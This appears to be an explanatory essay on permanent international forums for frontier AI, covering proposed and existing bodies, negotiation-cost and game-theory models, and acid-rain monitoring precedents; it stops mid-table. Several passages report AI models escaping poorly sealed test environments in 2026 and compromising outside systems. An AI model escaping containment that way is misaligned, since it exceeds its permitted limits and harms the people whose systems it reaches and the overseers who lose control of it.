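# Permanent international institutions for scientific work and rule-making on frontier AI

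## What a permanent forum is, and which ones frontier AI has

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) observed that models at the frontier a year before were already outdated and widely available. Governments discuss these systems mainly at occasional summits and in short-lived working groups. A permanent forum, or standing institution, would be an international body that meets continuously or on a fixed cycle, with its own staff, budget and procedures.

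The case for dealing with frontier AI internationally starts from how the models reach people. A company in one country sells access to customers in many others, so someone can misuse a model far from the regulator responsible for it and cause damage in yet another place. Ho and colleagues were concerned about help with dangerous chemicals and pathogens, and about software that finds and attacks weak points in critical infrastructure. A strict national law only partly protects a country, because models that other states permit still affect it. Governments also hesitate to regulate strictly on their own, for fear of losing ground to rivals. Many AI problems do not cross borders in this way, and a national regulator can deal with a biased hiring tool, for example.

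Much of this was prediction in 2023. By October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had called for an international body to oversee advanced AI after AI models escaped poorly sealed test environments and compromised outside systems, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which carries a Reuters story.

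### Permanent and one-off

A one-off negotiation is a set of talks that governments convene for a single agreement or summit and then dissolve. When the next problem arises, they have to start again, and may do so with many new negotiators and without the records of earlier talks. A permanent forum has staff who know the subject, keep records and call regular meetings, but governments have to fund it even when there is no pressing problem.

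Some international forums are more permanent than others. *International AI Institutions* (2023), a literature review by the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, distinguishes three kinds of body: formal organisations based on a founding document, such as the World Trade Organization (WTO); small secretariats that serve one treaty, such as the support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention; and informal groups of states, such as the G7 and the G20. The G7 meets every year but has no staff of its own.

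A permanent forum need not be a new organisation either. Governments can let strict domestic laws have effects abroad, apply existing international law to AI, or give existing organisations new tasks, and the Institute's reviewers warned that states have often come to prefer these options to founding new organisations. Some bodies also become more formal over time. The WTO, for example, grew out of the much looser General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

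### Three claims about permanence

Supporters of a permanent forum for frontier AI rely on three claims. One is that permanence lowers transaction costs, meaning the work of finding facts, meeting, bargaining, drafting and monitoring needed to reach and keep an agreement. A standing staff can establish a fact once and reuse it in later negotiations. How much this matters depends on whether that work is the obstacle to agreement. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026, around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, President Trump rejected global AI regulation while President Xi called for cooperation on safety. Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Making negotiation easier does little to change a refusal of that kind, but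 it may help more where governments share a goal and stall on the details.

Another claim is that continuous joint study makes national rules more coherent. The proposed mechanism is an epistemic community, a network of experts from several countries who share methods and standards of proof and advise their governments. In a joint testing exercise, for example, several institutes test the same AI model and compare methods and results. If the participants then help to write their countries' rules, those rules are likely to require compatible evidence from companies. Two countries could then accept the same test as proof even if they set different limits. The weak point is whether lawmakers follow the experts' advice. *International AI Institutions* cites a finding by von Ingersleben that technical experts from the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards, while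 governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones.

The remaining claim is that such a forum can avoid becoming a talking shop, whose meetings change neither rules nor conduct, even though companies hold the key facts. Many of those facts are commercially sensitive, meaning that disclosing them would help a company's competitors. They include model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training methods and unpublished test results. The usual proposal is managed access, in which inspectors or evaluators verify a stated point without seeing anything else. How much a forum would need from companies depends on what it wants to find out. Ho and colleagues noted that researchers can develop many tests through the interface a company offers its customers, but need the weights to study a model's inner mechanisms.

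Older institutions have procedures for turning talk into action. In peer review of states, members check whether one another's laws and regulators meet an agreed standard, as in the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. Under tacit acceptance, a rule change binds members after a set time unless enough of them object, so they cannot block it just by failing to respond. Both procedures require members to have already agreed on a standard or a treaty, and there is no global one for frontier AI.

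### Designs on paper

Ho and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, wrote before the first AI summit, and their paper is best read now as a survey of what people then thought possible. It lists eight functions for international bodies. Four concern science and technology: safety research, consensus on opportunities and risks, the development of frontier AI, and access to it. The other four concern rules: setting norms and standards, helping states implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips.

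They then grouped these functions into four institutions:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would work towards a shared scientific position, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate. The likeness is weakest in the evidence. A recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, and research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce by comparison.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states to adopt them and perhaps check compliance. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a precedent with real leverage, since states close their airspace to flights from countries without its certification. Ho and colleagues suggested import restrictions on AI as a counterpart. But billions of people already use AI, and the standards would have to chase a technology that changes faster than aircraft do.
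- A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build AI systems for countries that lack them, much as Gavi does with vaccines. A vaccine is hard to turn against anyone. A powerful general-purpose model is not.
- An AI Safety Project would be a shared facility, meaning laboratories, computers, instruments or models that several states pay for and use together. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is the usual model. CERN owns its accelerators, whereas the Project would have to obtain its objects of study from companies with good reasons to refuse.

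None of the four combines scientific work with rule-making. The mergers that Ho and colleagues considered would join the Safety Project with the Commission or the Collaborative, and all three are on the science side. Science and rule-making would be linked only through separate organisations. For instance, expert bodies might help the standard-setter keep up, or states might gain access to the Collaborative's models by accepting the rules.

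*International AI Institutions* covers more ground, with 49 proposals for new AI institutions sorted into seven models.

| Model | Task | Common examples | An objection in the case of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Give governments shared knowledge, without policy advice | IPCC | Almost two decades of international assessments preceded the IPCC; AI has no such groundwork |
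| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Help states to converge on a response | OECD, G7, G20 | Wide membership tends towards weak agreements, narrow membership towards rival camps |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Align national rules; sometimes certify countries | ICAO, FATF, WTO | Standards may lag behind the technology, and states need a reason to join |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Stop the spread or reckless use of a dangerous technology | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspectors cannot safeguard AI systems as they safeguard nuclear material |
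| Stabilisation and emergency response | Warn of emergencies and coordinate the response | Financial Stability Board | A response may come too late once a dangerous system is in use |
| International joint research | Pool money and talent | CERN, the ITER fusion project | It may draw safety researchers away from the companies, and models may leak |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Bring a technology to those without it | Gavi, the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | It may spread dangerous capabilities |

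These basic types also separate science from politics, as the IPCC does on principle. The review's suggestions for further research include hybrids. One of them, the "full-spectrum" consensus-building forum, would combine scientific and political consensus-building, possibly with emergency response, and comes closest to the permanent forum discussed here. Another, an "integrated regulator", would combine coordination of rules with monitoring and verification but leave the science to another body.

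Some individual proposals go further than the types. Whitfield proposed a UN framework convention on AI with an inspection authority for rules and an expert panel for advice. Mulgan and colleagues proposed a Global AI Observatory that would keep an incident database and a registry of important systems, and offer states model laws. Gutierrez suggested a forum of member states that decides by supermajority, with a permanent technical secretariat beside it. The Antarctic Treaty is a working precedent. Its Committee for Environmental Protection gives expert advice to the regular meetings of the treaty states. Governments run most Antarctic research, though, so the committee's experts do not depend on companies for their evidence.

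The reviewers found most of the proposals vague about what the institution would need in order to work. The vagueness has continued since 2023. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts behind the phrase "CERN for AI".

### Bodies that exist in late 2026

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Some now use other names. Their network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains. The UK government announced the change after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and became Network Coordinator. The new name fits a narrower programme,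 the science of measuring and evaluating AI. In 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), which gives third-party evaluators non-binding guidance on choosing benchmarks and making results comparable. Members also represent national interests. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, wrote that the American institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

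The United Nations has a pair of AI bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025. The panel first met in person in Madrid in April 2026, and its preliminary report was due on 1 July. The first Dialogue followed in Geneva days later. Partnership on AI, a non-profit with more than 150 partner organisations, says the Dialogue brings together governments, companies, academics and civil society. Finlay (2026) wrote in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that the panel builds the evidence and the Dialogue turns it into direction for policymakers. She heads Partnership on AI and helped to lead the Dialogue's session on safety, so she writes as a hopeful insider. She also counted the UK-funded safety report, an expert review of research chaired by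 Bengio, among efforts that have moved "largely in isolation".

On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine states signed an agreement to establish China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Gokce (2026) adds in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* that China first put the idea forward a year earlier. Ratification, staff and a budget normally come after signature.

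The newest arrangement is a bilateral US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House announced in September 2026 and said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which agree on an exchange of views and a channel for incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the talks to cover testing practices and human control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The two presidents met on 19 November, but it is less clear whether the Dialogue itself has held a session. The one AI agreement Bessent described after that meeting, on human involvement in military decisions, appeared in no written statement, as VOA noted. The leaders are expected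 to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

| Body | Founded | Members | Staff or secretariat | What it may do | Latest or next meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | November 2024 | Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US and the EU | UK coordinates; national institutes do the work | Compare methods, test jointly, publish voluntary guidance | Latest: Seoul, 2026 |
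| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | August 2025 | 40 researchers | Support from the UN Secretariat | Assess evidence and report | Latest: preliminary report, July 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | August 2025 | All UN member states; companies, academics and civil society take part | Support from the UN Secretariat | Discuss cooperation and good practice | Next: New York, 2027 |
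| International AI Safety Report | Commissioned in November 2023 | Independent experts, with advisers whom governments nominate | UK-funded secretariat | Summarise research, without policy advice | Roughly yearly editions |
| AI summit series | November 2023 | Varies with the host's invitations | None; each host organises its own | Issue declarations and collect voluntary pledges | Next: Geneva, June 2027 |
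| OECD work on AI | AI Principles, 2019 | OECD countries and others that adhere | The OECD's permanent secretariat in Paris | Recommend principles, gather data on national policies | Continuous committee work |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | 2023 | Seven states and the EU | None; the presidency rotates yearly | Issue a voluntary code of conduct for developers | Yearly G7 summits |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Agreement signed July 2026 | 29 founding states | Seat in Shanghai | Promote cooperation on AI and its governance | Latest: signing, July 2026 |
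| US-China dialogue | September 2026 | Two states | Officials of the two governments | Exchange views, alert each other to incidents | Exchange due by November 2026 |

The OECD comes closest to being a permanent forum, since it has staff, a budget and procedures all year round. But frontier AI is a small part of its work, and China is not a member. The summits are closer to a series of one-off negotiations.

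### Functions that no body performs

Building consensus on opportunities and risks is now the best served of the eight functions that Ho and colleagues listed. The UN panel, the safety report and the OECD all contribute to it. Several bodies also set norms, but all of them are voluntary.

There is almost no international monitoring of frontier AI. No body in the table has the authority to check whether a state or company follows a rule, and none reviews national AI regulators the way FATF members review one another's. The nearest thing is self-reporting by companies under the G7 code, which the OECD collects. Ho and colleagues described a range of monitoring methods, from self-reporting at the mild end to inspections of large data centres at the other.

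None of the nine runs a shared facility. The institutes in the network test models together, but each brings its own staff and computers. No international body builds frontier models or provides access to them on the scale of the proposed Collaborative. Individual states still control the inputs, chiefly through export controls on advanced chips. The United States uses these controls against China, its counterpart in the newest dialogue.

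The largest gap is the lack of a global forum that combines scientific work with binding rule-making. The network has technical staff but no mandate to negotiate, and the G7, whose leaders can negotiate, has no laboratory. The UN panel reports to a political forum, the Dialogue, which cannot adopt binding rules. Binding law on AI comes from regional institutions without global membership, such as the EU, with its AI Act, and the Council of Europe, with its convention on AI and human rights.

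There is also no public, international record of AI incidents. The US-China channel, if it works, will carry alerts only between two governments. The scientists who wrote in October 2026 asked for an international body that would set containment standards for AI models with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry of serious incidents, eventually open to the public. But Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, considers the AI Act sufficient for the risks from rogue AI systems, according to Report. That may be true for companies that want to sell in Europe, but the Act does not cover a model that a company elsewhere is still testing and has no plans to offer there.

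## How a permanent forum changes the cost of negotiating

The argument that permanence makes agreements easier to reach comes mainly from the political scientist Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), a book about how governments cooperate when no dominant power makes them. Keohane starts from an idea in economics that people should find any deal that benefits all of them if they have clear legal rights, know the relevant facts and can bargain for free. International politics meets none of these conditions. No court reliably enforces promises between states, each government knows things about its own conduct that others cannot see, and talks take money, staff and time. So agreements can fail even when every party would gain from them.

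Two governments might both want companies to check, before releasing a new model, whether it could help someone make biological weapons. Each would accept this rule if the other did, but neither can tell whether the other's companies run the tests properly, and they have no common definition of a pass. Their officials need a year to draft one, and the models change in that time, so the rule fails even though neither government objects to it.

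### What a lasting body supplies

Keohane used "regime" to mean the rules, norms and procedures that governments share on an issue. A permanent forum is a regime with a staff and a budget. It gives governments information, among other things. Members report on what they do, and written rules define a breach in advance, so a government can tell cheating from a misunderstanding. In the example above, the staff would draft the definition of a pass once and keep the test records.

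Another benefit is that governments can link issues. When one body handles several subjects, a government that loses on one can gain on another. For instance, a state that accepts limits on releasing models might get other countries' test results in return. Talks on a single subject leave little to trade. Linkage can also do harm, since a quarrel over chip exports may disrupt talks about testing that would otherwise have gone smoothly.

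Reputation matters too. A government that breaks a promise in a body where it will need the same partners next month on five other matters weakens its position in all of them. A one-off negotiation lacks this deterrent because the partners stop meeting when it ends.

Keohane's *The demand for international regimes* (1982) predicted that governments would want regimes more as issues became more entangled. AI fits that description well, because chips, cyberattacks, biosecurity and trade all affect one another. The theory explains why governments with a common interest would pay for a forum, but not why President Trump refuses any global rule.

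Many treaties work without an organisation. In *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations*, Abbott and Snidal (1998) argue that states use organisations for two properties, centralisation and independence. Centralisation means that one stable structure does the collective work, so members do not each have to collect the same facts or organise each meeting from scratch. Independence means that the staff have some autonomy within limits the members set. A government may accept a test result from a neutral secretariat that it would dismiss if it came from a rival.

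Governments do not always want these properties. Vabulas and Snidal (2014) argued in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* that states turn to informal bodies such as the G7 when they need more flexibility, speed or ambiguity, or weaker enforcement. This is awkward for supporters of a permanent AI forum, because the two governments that matter most for frontier AI, the United States and China, have shown a preference for these things. Their dialogue has no secretariat and no written rules on enforcement.

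### A simple cost model

Whether a standing body saves money depends mostly on how often governments need to negotiate. Suppose that each one-off negotiation costs *s* to set up (choosing a host, finding experts, agreeing an agenda) and *b* to bargain. A permanent forum costs *F* a year to run whether or not anyone negotiates, but each round of bargaining then costs only *c*. With *r* rounds a year, one-off talks cost *r*(*s* + *b*) and the forum costs *F* + *rc*. The forum is cheaper when

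*r*(*s* + *b* − *c*) > *F*.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, let *s* = 4, *b* = 6, *c* = 5 and *F* = 10. Each round in the forum then saves 4 + 6 − 5 = 5 units, so two rounds a year cover the fixed cost.

| Rounds a year | One-off talks | Permanent forum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 |
| 6 | 60 | 40 |

The break-even point is quite sensitive to *c*. If the forum saves the set-up cost but doesn't make the bargaining itself any easier, so that *c* = *b* = 6, break-even rises to two and a half rounds a year. If a permanent seat makes governments bargain harder and *c* climbs to 9, break-even rises to ten rounds a year. At *c* = 10 the forum never breaks even.

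AI probably increases *r*. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, observes that AI capabilities advance faster than any institutional process can characterise them, let alone regulate them. An agreement that names a test, a computing threshold or a list of dangerous abilities may need review within months. Treaties with built-in revision procedures can handle some of these changes, but someone still has to propose each revision. However, *r* counts only the rounds that governments are willing to hold, so if Washington or Beijing stays away, *r* remains low even when fast technical progress creates a need for talks.

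In practice, *F* depends on what the body does. Wallsten, an economist at the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, proposes an independent research institution with about fourteen resident scholars and a budget of some $12 million a year. It would study incentives and institutions, without access to proprietary models. Testing costs more. The UK committed £100 million over two years when it set up its AI safety institute in 2023. A forum that only convened diplomats and researchers would cost about as much as Wallsten's institution, and one with laboratories would cost more than the UK's.

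The AI summits suggest that one-off gatherings can spread attention thin. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) reports that Indian officials estimated a quarter of a million people would join the conference and expo in New Delhi in February 2026. Chatham House expected useful conversations there but judged the platform too crowded for a meaningful governance agreement. Wallsten, writing the next month, saw the summit as a further drift towards broad economic themes.

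Wallsten also doubts that easier coordination is what governments lack. He points out that "AI safety" has at least four meanings, ranging from research on whether AI systems pursue the intended goals to the design of governing institutions, so officials who use the phrase are often discussing different problems. Nuclear strategists at the RAND Corporation and elsewhere needed about fifteen years to work out ideas such as second-strike capability, on which later arms control depended. If Wallsten is right, a new forum would not lower *c* much until somebody did the equivalent work for AI. The forum's permanent staff could do part of it, but Wallsten would prefer a freestanding institute with an irrevocable endowment, partly because the US government dismantled and repurposed its own AI safety institute in under two years.

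### Repeated meetings and the temptation to cheat

The cost model covers reaching an agreement, but governments also have to keep it. Game theory gives a precise reason why they are more likely to do so if they expect to meet again.

Suppose that two governments agree to hold back any frontier model until it passes a shared safety test. In each period, each of them either complies or cheats. Four letters describe what a government gets in one period:

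- *T*, the temptation, when it cheats and the other complies
- *R*, the reward, when both comply
- *P*, the punishment, when both have stopped complying
- *S*, the sucker's payoff, when it complies and the other cheats

In a prisoner's dilemma *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, so each does better in the short run by cheating, yet both would rather comply together than cheat together. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a government gives to the next period compared with the present one. Assume also that once either side cheats, both stop complying for good. A government that always complies then gets *R* in every period, worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total. A government that cheats gets *T* once and *P* ever after, worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

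δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A government that gives the next period a weight of 0.8 values compliance at 15 and cheating at 9, so it keeps the deal. A government that expects to leave office soon and gives it a weight of 0.3 will cheat.

A permanent forum can raise δ, because a fixed calendar makes the next meeting more certain. It can also lower the threshold δ must meet, because regular reporting shortens the time before anyone notices a breach. If the partner needs two periods to notice, the cheater collects *T* twice and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.5, or δ of at least about 0.71. A government with a δ of 0.6 would keep the agreement under quick detection but break it under slow detection.

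The problem with frontier AI is the size of *T*, the payoff from cheating. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), describes a contest between the United States and China in which each side hopes to gain an advantage the other could not match. If *T* is 21 instead of 5, the threshold rises to 18/20, or 0.9. Punishment may also stop deterring cheaters. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, noted that retaliation may not sustain cooperation where today's gain shifts tomorrow's bargaining power. If a cheater does as well after the deal collapses as before it, *P* = *R* and the threshold is 1, which no government that discounts the future at all can meet.

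### A longer future also rewards holding out

Fearon, also a political scientist, had a more general objection to the theory. Governments have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and they usually disagree about which one to choose. The more they care about the future, the more a better deal is worth to them and the longer they will wait for it. So when governments expect to keep dealing with each other, an agreement is easier to enforce but can take longer to reach.

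His model has two stages. In the first, two states each hold out for the deal they prefer until one gives in. In the second, they play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the deal they have chosen. A simple case shows where the delay comes from. Let the yearly gain that the states have to divide be 1, and let there be two possible deals, each of which gives the whole gain to a different state. Without an agreement each state loses *k* a year, and both discount the future at a rate *i* a year. The better deal is then worth 1/*i* more than the worse one over time. At *i* = 0.1 that prize is 10. If *k* = 5, another year without agreement costs a state 5 compared with conceding now. Waiting and conceding are equally attractive when the other side is giving in at a rate of 5/10, or 0.5 a year. Both sides are in this position, so agreement arrives at a combined rate of 1 a year, after an average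 delay of

1/(*i* × 2*k*) = 1/(0.1 × 10) = 1 year.

About 63% of such disputes end within the first year. If the states become more patient and *i* falls to 0.05, the average delay doubles to two years. If *i* is 0.1 but *k* is only 1, the average delay is five years. Disputes settle faster when the two deals are closer together, because less is at stake.

These are the slowest outcomes the model allows, and in others one side concedes at once. Fearon also admitted that the result is less secure when states can split the difference in many ways. Standard bargaining theory predicts immediate agreement if both sides know each other's limits, but if they do not, a state may still hold out to convince the other that it needs a good offer.

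Enforcement is a larger worry than bargaining where governments cannot detect cheating, because they then have no reason to bargain seriously. Arms control in the 1950s fits this only in part. Moscow refused on-site inspection, and the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, used the talks mainly for propaganda. But Fearon concluded that bargaining was the larger obstacle even then, because Dulles believed that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output for ever and that the United States would get a better outcome by waiting. Monitoring did limit what the two sides could agree on. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was feasible because each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests without inspectors, and reconnaissance satellites later made the missile limits of 1972 feasible in the same way. At the early stage, a forum that improves monitoring does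 mostly good.

Once monitoring works, holding out for better terms is most likely to be the main obstacle to agreement when governments expect the agreement to last, different deals favour different sides, and each day of delay does little harm. The missile talks met these conditions, and they stalled over which missiles to count and what levels to set.

The situation with frontier AI in late 2026 looks closer to that of the 1950s, with weak checks on compliance and a leading state that sees little need to settle. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry through a treaty. For now, the stronger argument for a permanent forum is that it helps check compliance, though better checks alone would not give the United States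 a reason to settle. If checks become workable, Fearon's problem will matter more.

The pace of AI complicates this, possibly in a forum's favour. Fearon's logic implies that states settle faster when the gains from a deal will soon expire. An agreement on how to run one kind of cyber evaluation may be out of date in a year, so states have little reason to spend that year fighting over it. They have more reason to fight over voting rules, seats and the choice of headquarters, which will last much longer. Fearon concluded, paradoxically, that states may find it harder to agree on setting up a regime if they expect it to be strong. For an AI forum this suggests a modest founding charter and technical agreements with expiry dates, although a temporary agreement can still set a precedent worth fighting over.

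Fearon allowed that permanent bodies can help governments bargain. Precedents from past rounds give them something to converge on. Rules about who may propose what, and when, can prevent some stalemates, and a breakdown does more political damage when it threatens a whole institution. In talks among many states, a government that holds out also risks the others making a deal without it. That threat works against a middle-sized country but hardly against the United States or China, since an agreement on frontier AI that excluded either one would leave out a large share of the models.

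### Evidence from trade and arms talks

The historical record can illustrate both theories but is less help in choosing between them. Trade offers the most natural comparison, because governments negotiated for decades under one lasting framework, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Its Kennedy Round took three years, from 1964 to 1967, the Tokyo Round about six, and the Uruguay Round more than seven, ending in 1994. The Doha Round began in 2001 under the WTO and never reached an overall conclusion. Negotiations became slower under permanent institutions, but they also became harder. Between the Kennedy and Uruguay rounds, the number of participants roughly doubled, the agenda grew from tariffs to services and patents, and governments had already made the easier bargains. The later rounds also produced deeper agreements, which may be why they took longer.

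In Fearon's account of the delays, Kennedy Round negotiators made the decisive concessions only just before the US president's negotiating authority expired. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fear of cheating played a small part, and Fearon cites research that found little sign of it at the 1978 Bonn economic summit. But the prospect of damaging the whole trade system put pressure on governments to settle, which a one-off negotiation could not have done.

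Fearon's broader test compared types of agreement by how long governments expected them to last. Disputes over territory and constitutions, where a settlement may bind for generations, often drag on for years, while joint interventions in currency markets are usually agreed quickly. This fits his model, but the comparison is rough because territory differs from currency in many other ways. Fearon called his assessment preliminary and saw no good way to measure how much different leaders discount the future. A study of monetary cooperation between the world wars used government instability as a stand-in for this, but its author expected it to explain only a small part of the differences between countries.

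Selection effects weaken the evidence further. Governments tend to negotiate where they already think an agreement would hold, and to make only commitments they expect to be able to enforce. Good compliance inside a permanent body may therefore mean that members promised little, and governments may create such bodies mainly where they would have agreed anyway. A convincing test would compare similar disputes with and without a standing forum, measuring how long agreement took and how much it required of members. None of these cases provides that comparison. They are decent evidence that permanent institutions do not prevent hard bargaining, but weak evidence on whether the same governments would have done better or worse without them.

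### Waiting for a crisis

A more radical objection to these calculations is that negotiating costs are irrelevant until something goes badly wrong. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the deadlock on AI to the interests of the main players, and think that neither better-designed summits nor clearer principles can remove it. They write that rapid progress may become possible only once the consequences of inaction are too serious for governments and companies to ignore. Their examples of events that might bring this about, none of which they wish for, include a financial failure, the misuse of autonomous weapons and the loss of control over an AI system.

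In Fearon's model, a crisis can shorten the delay before an agreement without any change in the institution, because it raises *k*, the yearly cost of having no agreement. In the worked case, raising *k* from 1 to 5 cuts the average delay from five years to one.

The usual reply, also made in the Chatham House paper, is that how quickly governments respond to a shock depends on which institutions and procedures already exist. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments negotiated two international conventions at the IAEA by that September, one on early notification and one on assistance. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, they turned the existing Financial Stability Forum into the stronger Financial Stability Board. The WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in 2017, but it led to very little international governance because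 no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. Chatham House writes in its recommendations that crises more often activate existing mechanisms than create new ones.

Wilkinson and colleagues add that the chance to act is short because attention fades and interests regroup. Set-up delays therefore do far more harm in the month after a disaster than in a quiet year, which changes the cost model. A forum can be worth having even if it holds too few rounds to break even on routine talks. In the invented example, a forum that holds one round a year costs 5 units more than one-off talks. If the chance of a serious crisis is 5% a year, the forum covers that extra cost as long as being already set up when the crisis comes is worth at least 100 units.

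But having a permanent body may not be enough. After the World Health Organization declared an emergency in January 2020, countries responded to COVID-19 in very different ways. Official counts put the deaths above 7 million. In 2008, by contrast, banks were failing in all the major economies at once, which gave governments the same reason to act. An existing body also responds to a crisis with the members it already has, and poorer countries had little say in the financial reforms.

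Some practitioners think it is a mistake to wait for the right institution. A former OECD chief of staff, writing in IPS Journal in 2026, recalled that governments created the International Energy Agency swiftly after the oil shocks of the 1970s and the FATF in 1989, in both cases starting from the task and the expertise it required. But both bodies involved mostly allied, wealthy states, and the energy agency grew up within the existing OECD. A new AI body would need to include rival states. The same writer notes that the OECD's 2021 deal on a minimum corporate tax unravelled when the United States withdrew.

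The escapes of AI models from their test environments in 2026 were a small trial of the argument that crises prompt international cooperation. Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have since proposed common safety protocols, compulsory risk assessments before release and an international agency for frontier AI. The United States and China agreed on a channel for incidents. Neither step has produced a binding rule, and Trump rejected global regulation after both. Wilkinson and colleagues expect the most cooperation after crises that hurt all the major powers alike, which these incidents did not.

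## How shared measurement has helped states agree

Governments can check one another's compliance only if they agree on what to measure and trust the readings. In two cases that began during the Cold War, scientists from rival states spent years building a common measuring system, and governments later wrote treaties that relied on it. One system tracked sulphur pollution across Europe and the other detected underground nuclear explosions.

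### Sulphur over Europe

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and ammonia dissolve in cloud droplets. Europe's prevailing wind comes from the south-west, so sulphur from the industrial regions of Britain, France and Germany drifted towards Scandinavia, where many soils are poor at neutralising acid. Norway would have lost the fish in its lakes even if it had closed all its power stations.

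An OECD study in the 1970s estimated how much air pollution crossed borders. In 1979 governments from both sides of the Iron Curtain signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution. The convention set no limits on emissions, but it committed the parties to EMEP, a joint programme for monitoring air pollution and tracing its sources.

EMEP collects emission figures from governments, measures air and rain at stations, and models how pollution travels between countries. Each part helps to check the others. For example, if a government understates its emissions, the model will predict less sulphur in neighbouring countries than the stations there measure. EMEP links instruments that each state runs, whereas CERN's member states share machines in one place. The network has more than 200 stations in 40 countries, according to InforMEA, a UN information service on environmental treaties.

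Until 1984, EMEP depended on the UN Environment Programme and voluntary contributions from governments, according to the preamble of the *Protocol dealing with Long-Term Financing* (1984). The protocol introduced compulsory contributions. UNECE (2000), the UN commission that hosts the convention, reported that Canada and the United States, which lie outside the area EMEP covers, were still paying voluntarily in 2000.

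In 1985 twenty-one states signed a protocol in Helsinki to cut their sulphur emissions by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. A party could instead cut the amount that crossed its borders, an option that would have been of little use without estimates of those flows. A uniform percentage looked fair and was easy to negotiate, but it ignored where the sulphur landed and what it cost to remove. All the parties complied, but critics objected that the cuts did too little about the damage.

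### The RAINS model

In 1983 the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, began developing RAINS, a computer model that would combine the chemistry, geography and cost of acid rain. Chemists, ecologists and economists from many countries built it. Scientific organisations in both East and West funded the institute, which made it harder for either bloc to dismiss the results as the other's propaganda.

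RAINS took in four kinds of information:

- how much energy each country expected to use, which by 1998 the model divided into 22 fuel types and six economic sectors, according to UNECE (1998)
- the available methods of cutting emissions, with their costs
- the share of each country's pollution that would land in each part of Europe, for which it relied on EMEP
- the critical loads of local ecosystems, meaning the amount of acid they can absorb each year without long-term damage

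Critical loads vary widely. Soil that formed from limestone neutralises acid easily, while soil on granite does not.

Delegates could enter current policies and see the resulting emissions for up to 40 years ahead, or they could enter an environmental goal and get the cheapest set of national cuts that would reach it. In simplified form, the sulphur that lands in area *j* is

*D*ⱼ = *b*ⱼ + Σᵢ *t*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢ

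where *E*ᵢ is what country *i* emits, *t*ᵢⱼ is the share of it that lands in *j*, and *b*ⱼ is sulphur from other sources. The model searches for the emissions that keep every *D*ⱼ within its limit at the lowest total cost.

Equal cuts can waste money when removing pollution costs more in one country than in another. In a hypothetical case, countries A and B each emit 100 units of sulphur and want to cut the total by 60. Removing a unit costs 1 in A and 3 in B, so cutting 30 units in each country would cost 120, while making all the cuts in A would cost 60.

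| Plan | A cuts | B cuts | Cost to A | Cost to B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 120 |
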